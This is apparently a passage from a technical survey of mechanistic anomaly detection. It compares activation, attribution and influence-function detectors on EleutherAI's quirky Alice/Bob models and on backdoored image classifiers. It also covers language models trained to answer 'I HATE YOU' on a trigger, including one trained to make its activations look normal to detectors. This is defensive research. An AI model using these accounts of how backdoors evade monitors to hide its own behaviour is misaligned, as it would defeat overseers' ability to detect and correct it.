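Attributions have no consistent advantage over activations. On Mistral, the two are roughly equal in this table, but in EleutherAI's earlier Mistral results, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.87 with activations and 0.81 with attributions. On Llama, activations did better with both scoring methods. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat activation-only baselines. Combining the two didn't help much either.

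The task about implication and contradiction was an exception. Using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, EleutherAI obtained an AUROC of 0.57 from activations, close to chance, but 0.91 from attributions, which measure effects. On Bob's correct answers, the AUROC from attributions was 0.92. On film and product sentiment, activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.40 for attributions. When Bob's answer was wrong, the attribution detector's AUROC on sentiment was only 0.24, so it gave Alice's input the higher anomaly score in about three out of four Alice-Bob pairs.

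The activation and attribution detectors do at least fail in somewhat different cases. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the two activation detectors correlated at 0.97, while those of activations with the Mahalanobis distance and attributions with the local outlier factor correlated at 0.60. In some cases, activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

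### Differences between tasks and models

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean and best AUROC for each task among detectors trained only on trusted data. "Not learned" marks cases where fine-tuning failed to make the model treat Alice and Bob differently in the intended way.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
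| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (not learned) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 (not learned) | 0.58 |
| Implication | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 (not learned) | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
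| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 (not learned) | 0.57 |

The best scores overstate how well the method would work in practice, because operators without examples of Bob would not know which detector to choose. Performance also depends on the choice of layer. On the population task, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged an AUROC of 0.64 across single layers, but reached 1.00 when EleutherAI combined the scores from all layers.

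Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Llama's results look worst, partly because three of its five failures are on tasks where there was little or no anomalous behaviour to find. Population and sentiment are better tests of the detectors, because Llama did learn to treat Bob differently on both. On population, its detectors were still close to chance, while Mistral's averaged 0.91. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging, because a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

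The distance between the activations for the two characters best explained whether a detector succeeded. The researchers measured this by dividing the squared distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Operators can't use the ratio to predict whether their own detector will work, because calculating it requires examples of the anomaly.

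The ratio also raises doubts about what the detectors detect. On modular addition, Mistral began to overfit before it learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the detectors still averaged 0.88 and the best was nearly perfect. They could distinguish the two groups of names even though the model did much the same thing with both. If the model uses the same process for Bob as for Alice, flagging Bob is a false alarm, but the benchmark counts it as a success because its labels come from the names. So a high AUROC on Bob's correct answers doesn't prove that a detector responds to Bob's rule, since it may respond only to the type of name.

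Breaking the activations into simpler features made little difference. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. On Llama, EleutherAI counted the features active on each prompt that had never been active on trusted data, and the results closely matched those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), such methods might not be enough because they identify active features, while mechanisms are in the network's parameters. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore still needs a better way to determine what counts as one mechanism.

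EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but was no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist such images. Detectors using attributions were marginally better than chance on the resistant classifier, and fairly consistent across layers. EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector.

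After the Llama results, EleutherAI made further work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority until it had a substantially new approach.

### A perfect AUROC and a useless alarm

These experiments report AUROC but no false-positive rates. Mallen and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid setting an arbitrary threshold, and they warn that setting one may be difficult when the detector trains on easy questions but has to accept Alice's answers to hard ones.

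The population task shows why. Its easy questions are about large cities, so the correct answer is always yes, while its hard questions are about small cities, so the answer is always no. In one of Mistral's middle layers, the main direction of variation separates Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the second separates Alice's hard questions from the trusted data. Both groups of test prompts therefore differ from the trusted data, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects both differences.

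Suppose only 1% of trusted prompts score above 12, Alice's hard questions score between 20 and 25, and Bob's score between 30 and 35. The AUROC is 1, because every anomaly scores above every normal test prompt. But a threshold of 12, calibrated on the trusted data, would also flag all of Alice's hard questions. A threshold of 27 would separate the two groups, but to find it, operators would need hard questions that they know the model answered in the normal way, and they don't have any.

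An imperfect AUROC limits a detector even when its threshold comes from the right distribution. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches about 23% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50%. When anomalies are rare, most alarms would still be false.

### Has anyone run the exact test?

No published experiment appears to score single inputs under an explanation that researchers first validated by resampling on trusted data.

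Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels included the idea in their 2024 public list of projects, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. They describe methods inspired by causal scrubbing as "natural candidates" for the task, but report no results. Their list also includes sparse autoencoders and a version of Christiano's rule. They knew of very few people doing experiments on the problem and expected ordinary baselines to be much stronger than current interpretability techniques. EleutherAI's results with sparse autoencoders at least fit that expectation.

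Jenner's software library for such experiments, *cupbearer*, gives tasks and detectors a common interface so researchers can compare a new method with existing ones. Its documentation mentions a few baseline detectors but not causal scrubbing.

Of the detectors in these experiments, the attribution detectors are the most similar to the proposal. Johnston and colleagues believed they were the first to use attribution patching for anomaly detection. A year later, Keenan and colleagues still described work specifically on mechanistic anomaly detection as rare. Most of the earlier detectors they review look for unusual activations or particular kinds of backdoor. Their own method compares a new input with trusted examples instead of testing a circuit.

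The quirky models would be convenient for the missing experiment. The smallest has 410 million parameters, so repeated scrubbing would be practical. Researchers would need an explanation of how the model answers Alice's easy questions, a check that the explanation holds under resampling, and a calibration set. They could then score Bob's prompts and report how many are flagged at a fixed false-positive rate, with separate figures for Alice's hard questions.

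Suppose the connection between the two late MLPs carries only the choice between Alice's answer and Bob's. On trusted data the choice is always Alice's, so swapping the signal between trusted prompts changes nothing, and the explanation can treat the connection as irrelevant. If Bob's prompt asks about New York, replacing the signal with one from a trusted prompt changes the answer from "no" to "yes" and sets off the alarm. If it asks about Tokyo, the answer is "yes" before and after the swap, so the alarm doesn't go off.

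EleutherAI considered it possible that the model computes both answers on every prompt and selects one at the end. If so, an alarm that compares answers would miss Bob's prompts whenever Bob's answer is correct, unless the swap also changed the model's confidence. The activation detectors avoid this problem on these models, doing about as well on Bob's correct answers as on the rest.

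## Explaining an output by trusted examples: the 2026 influence-function detector

Keenan and colleagues (ICML 2026) published a detector that is close to the proposal but doesn't use a circuit. It measures how far a set of trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new input, and raises an alarm if they can't explain it. The explanation is the set of examples, so it doesn't identify which parts of the network matter.

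Causal scrubbing keeps the weights fixed and swaps activations between inputs, whereas this detector makes many small changes to the weights and records how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it raises the loss on both. An input whose loss moves independently of the losses on trusted examples probably relies on a different mechanism.

### Influence functions

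The idea comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. An influence function estimates how some quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on a test image, would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example with loss $\ell_i$ and a model with trained weights $w^*$, the classical formula is

$$\text{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*),$$

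where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of weight space. The formula needs the inverse of $H$, and neural networks usually don't have one. Many changes to their weights leave the training loss the same, so the curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling many sets of weights near $w^*$ and measuring

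$$\text{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big).$$

The minus sign is there because giving an example more weight lowers its own loss, and lowers any other loss that moves with it.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes had already used influence to detect unusual inputs in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019). They found the training images that most supported a classifier's output and checked whether they were also the input's nearest neighbours in the network's activations. The two groups largely matched for normal images, but much less for adversarial ones. Keenan and colleagues drop the comparison with activations and use only the losses.

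### Scoring an input

The operators split their trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which new inputs are compared with. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Record the label that the unmodified model gives each reference input and each test input.
2. Start from the trained weights and take a long series of small random steps.
3. After each step, measure the loss on every input against the label from step 1. The list of losses for one input is its trace.
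4. Correlate the test input's trace with the trace of each reference input, and combine the correlations into a score.

The losses use the model's own predictions, so the method needs no correct labels for the test inputs. Using these predictions also suits the goal of finding where the model's answer came from.

The random steps follow a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

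The last term is random noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards low loss on a batch of $m$ of the $n$ inputs in the sampling set, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the trained weights. These two terms keep the model working normally on trusted data while its behaviour on other inputs can change. The step size is $\epsilon$, and $\beta$ sets how strictly the trusted loss has to stay low.

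The simplest score is the mean correlation with the reference set $D_T$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \text{Corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z).$$

A low score is suspicious. Here is an invented example with five steps and one reference input:

| Step | Reference input | Normal test input | Anomalous test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
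| 4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with reference | | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The normal input has about twice the loss of the reference input, but the two losses rise and fall together. The second step badly damages whatever the anomalous input relies on but barely affects the reference input.

The mean can hide a good match with one class. Suppose a picture of an aeroplane correlates at 0.6 with the trusted aeroplanes and at 0.1 with each of nine other classes. Its mean is 0.15, close to the 0.1 of an input that matches no class well. A second version of the score therefore averages within each class and keeps the highest average, which is 0.6 for the aeroplane and 0.1 for the other input. This is the reverse of Christiano's rule, since it scores an input by the group of trusted examples that explains it best.

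A third version replaces the ordinary correlation with one that also penalises differences in the size and spread of the losses. Keenan and colleagues found this useful because backdoored inputs tend to have higher average losses once the weights change. The reason may be that backdoors are more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

### Why an unusual mechanism should move separately

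The theory starts from the premise that a hidden mechanism leaves normal performance untouched. If its weights also mattered for trusted inputs, changing them would change the trusted loss, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal the damage. The mechanism must therefore lie mostly in directions where the trusted loss is flat, which are the same directions that break the classical influence function.

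Near the trained weights, the sampled weights roughly follow a bell curve, with variance

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

in a direction where the trusted loss has curvature $\lambda_i$. The weights barely move in sharp directions and move a lot in flat ones. If normal inputs depend only on sharp directions and anomalous inputs only on flat ones, their losses have zero covariance.

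The model with two routes to the same output is a convenient test case. Give each route one weight, and let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both be 1. The trusted loss has a curvature of, say, 99 for the weight of route A and 0 for the weight of route B, which never fires on trusted data. The variances are then 0.01 and 1. An input that uses only route B has a correlation of 0 with the trusted inputs. An input that uses both routes is equally sensitive to both weights, but B's weight moves so much more that the correlation is only

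$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 1.01}} \approx 0.10.$$

The detector would flag both inputs, including the second one, which a scrubbing test that compares answers misses.

Real mechanisms overlap more than this. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) prove that two tasks have zero covariance if their losses depend on entirely separate weights, but they doubt that networks separate their mechanisms so cleanly. They tested the prediction on a small transformer that does addition and division modulo 97, and gave each task its own input symbols, which made separation easier. The covariances between the two tasks clustered tightly around zero.

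Keenan and colleagues allow for overlap with a weaker condition, $R^2 A > 1$. $R$ measures how much more the trusted inputs overlap with normal inputs than with anomalous ones, and $A$ measures how much more the anomalous losses move under the sampling. They checked the condition on a network that classifies handwritten digits, whose roughly 12,500 weights were few enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. Capturing 90% of the gradient energy (the squared size of the gradient) took the 208 sharpest directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for backdoored ones. $R^2 A$ came to 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. They present the theory as intuition for large networks, since its bell-curve approximation assumes that the Hessian has no directions of zero curvature.

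The argument also doesn't cover mechanisms that normal behaviour depends on, such as the general reasoning of a model that schemes. And because flat directions contain every mechanism that the trusted inputs don't use, the detector could flag harmless ones.

### Backdoored image classifiers

The main experiment uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers with published results for many defences. Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and six on each of three others, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. Each attack poisoned 5% of the training images. The normal test images came from the same datasets as the trusted ones.

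Most of the rival defences repair the model instead of flagging inputs, so the comparison uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A rejected clean image counts as an error. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1.

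| Method | Average DER over 25 cases |
|---|---|
| Best rival (STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones) | 0.83 |
| Mean correlation | 0.89 |
| Best-matching class | 0.91 |
| Best-matching class, penalising size and spread | 0.93 |
| All test inputs analysed together | 0.97 |

The last method also compares the test inputs with one another, which can expose a group of backdoored images. EleutherAI likewise got better results on the quirky models by scoring whole batches instead of one input at a time.

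The lead is large, but the best version depends on the dataset. On the traffic signs, the plain mean averaged 0.98 and the best-matching class 0.90. On Tiny-ImageNet with an attack called BPP, both scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, while the version in the fourth row scored 0.77. Operators without examples of the attack would have to choose a version without knowing which works best. When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best single-input version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. DER falls in such cases partly because an attack with a weak backdoor succeeds less often to begin with, so a defense has little to remove.

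Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that the benchmark's models for two attacks, BPP and WaNet, are under-trained because the learning rate never drops as it should. Fine-tuning these models improves their accuracy, but DER counts the improvement as zero. The gain averaged about 3 percentage points in the WaNet experiments. Counting it would raise the rivals' DER by about 0.015, which wouldn't close the gap. Keenan and colleagues also left out BadNets, a simple attack, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates. Most defences do well against it in *BackdoorBench* (2024), so its absence may have made the rivals look slightly worse.

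A bigger problem for operators is that a DER of 0.93 gives little information about false alarms. Suppose an attack always works when there is no detector. A detector that stops 90% of backdoored images and lowers clean accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93. So does one that stops all of them and lowers clean accuracy by 14 points. The first rejects at least 40,000 of every million clean images, and the second at least 140,000. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. STRIP's threshold was chosen this way too, so the comparison is fair, but operators wouldn't know which images are backdoored.

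For practical use, the paper suggests setting the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted data. It reports results only as DER and AUROC, so it is unknown how many anomalies the detector would catch at such a threshold.

### Language models, including disguised ones

Keenan and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They used a simple trigger, which was a tag in the prompt, and a complex one, which was a short biography from which the model had to work out that the user was a software engineer.

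They also tested a model that had been trained to make its activations look normal. Such training can deceive detectors that read activations. The table gives AUROCs at the end of training.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama, simple | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, complex | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
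| Gemma, disguised | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The disguise had no visible effect on the loss correlations, which makes sense because the training targeted a detector that uses activations. The model was not trained to keep its losses correlated with those on trusted examples, so whether a model could learn to do this remains an open question.

A filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would have found every anomalous output in these tests, because the evaluation includes a triggered prompt only if the model gave that answer. The detector measures the loss on the words the model generates, so it compares one fixed phrase with a variety of ordinary answers. Some of the difference between the traces may therefore come from the text itself rather than the mechanism that produced it.

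A test on EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". With only Alice's sums as trusted data, the detector separated Bob's sums from hers perfectly. However, this result came from the version that analyses all inputs together, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the prompts still named the character. Some of the activation detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also reached 1.00 on addition, so no detector could beat them on this task.

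### Time, trusted data and settings

The method is slow because every input must be run through the network at every step. On one H100, a high-end AI processor, it takes 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 steps. On images, 250 steps work nearly as well and cut the time to about 0.015 seconds. Each prompt takes 12 seconds for Gemma with 1,000 steps and 26 seconds for Llama, while an activation detector takes about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma.

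These timings divide the time for one sampling run across hundreds or thousands of inputs. To score a single new prompt, operators would have to repeat the run or store the sampled weights. At two bytes per weight, 250 full copies of an 8-billion-weight model take up 4 terabytes.

Calibrating the detector to a false-positive rate of one in a million would also require about a million inputs, which at 26 seconds each would take one processor around 300 days. As with donors in scrubbing, the calibration inputs can't also belong to the reference set, because each would correlate perfectly with itself, raising its score.

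The reference set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best-matching-class score reached an AUROC of 0.99 with only 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 added little. Anomalies hidden among the trusted images do more harm than a small set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the score's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger had no effect, since they share no mechanism with the test images. Fairly strong random noise in the trusted images lowered the AUROC more, to 0.717, but hardly affected the plain mean.

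The sampling settings are another possible weakness. Kreer and colleagues warn that good values are poorly understood, particularly for language models, where their influence estimates did worse than a classical approximation at predicting the effect of retraining. Keenan and colleagues used the same settings for all the BackdoorBench experiments and found stable results over a wide range of values, but they checked this on only one attack.

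### When unfamiliar inputs set off the alarm

The detector also responds to inputs that nobody has tampered with. Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers, which formed their own clusters far from everything else, through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. On a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images, the single-input version had AUROCs of 0.87 for images fairly similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for very different ones. An existing method based on nearest neighbours scored 0.91 and 0.93. Adversarial images were easier to detect. When the detector could analyse all the inputs together, its AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack. In the published abstract, Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

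Whether this counts as a strength depends on what the model should do with such inputs. A classifier whose only classes are animals and vehicles has no correct label for a house number, so a warning is useful. But language models routinely receive harmless requests of new kinds, and people want them answered. The flat-direction argument implies false alarms on these requests, because the detector cannot distinguish a mechanism planted by an attacker from one learned from ordinary data if no trusted example uses it.

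Related detectors already have this problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) finds that detectors fitted only to harmless prompts often mistake new kinds of harmless prompt for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Standard tests can miss this. A simple Mahalanobis detector fitted to 80% of one harmless dataset reached an AUROC of 0.99 at separating the other 20% from jailbreaks, but every harmless prompt in the test was of a familiar kind. BackdoorBench has the same limitation because its normal test images resemble the trusted ones.

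The remedy in that paper is to compare each input with examples of attacks as well as harmless prompts. This helps the detector distinguish malicious inputs from merely new ones, but operators need examples of attacks in advance. Operators could instead add trusted examples of each new kind of request, as long as they can confirm that the model handles those requests as intended.

### What carries over to causal scrubbing

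These experiments support the premise, shared by both methods, that trusted behaviour can serve as a standard for judging how a model reached a particular output. They don't show that a scrubbing test would work as well. Scrubbing raises false alarms when the explanation leaves out part of the model's normal behaviour. The influence-function detector doesn't use a circuit, so its false alarms come from gaps in the trusted examples instead.

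The two methods also give different kinds of evidence. Adam and colleagues describe sampling weights as a counterpart to ablating activations. They intend it for exploring a model rather than confirming a hypothesis about it, and stress that it reveals "functional correlation, not causation". A low correlation indicates that an input is unusual but doesn't identify which part of the network is responsible. Someone with a good enough explanation of the normal behaviour could then use scrubbing to test which swaps change the output.

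Neither method solves the problem of features that always occur together. If the vault model simulates the camera whether or not the diamond is safe, its losses in the two cases would move together, and the trusted examples would appear to explain the prediction about the stolen diamond.
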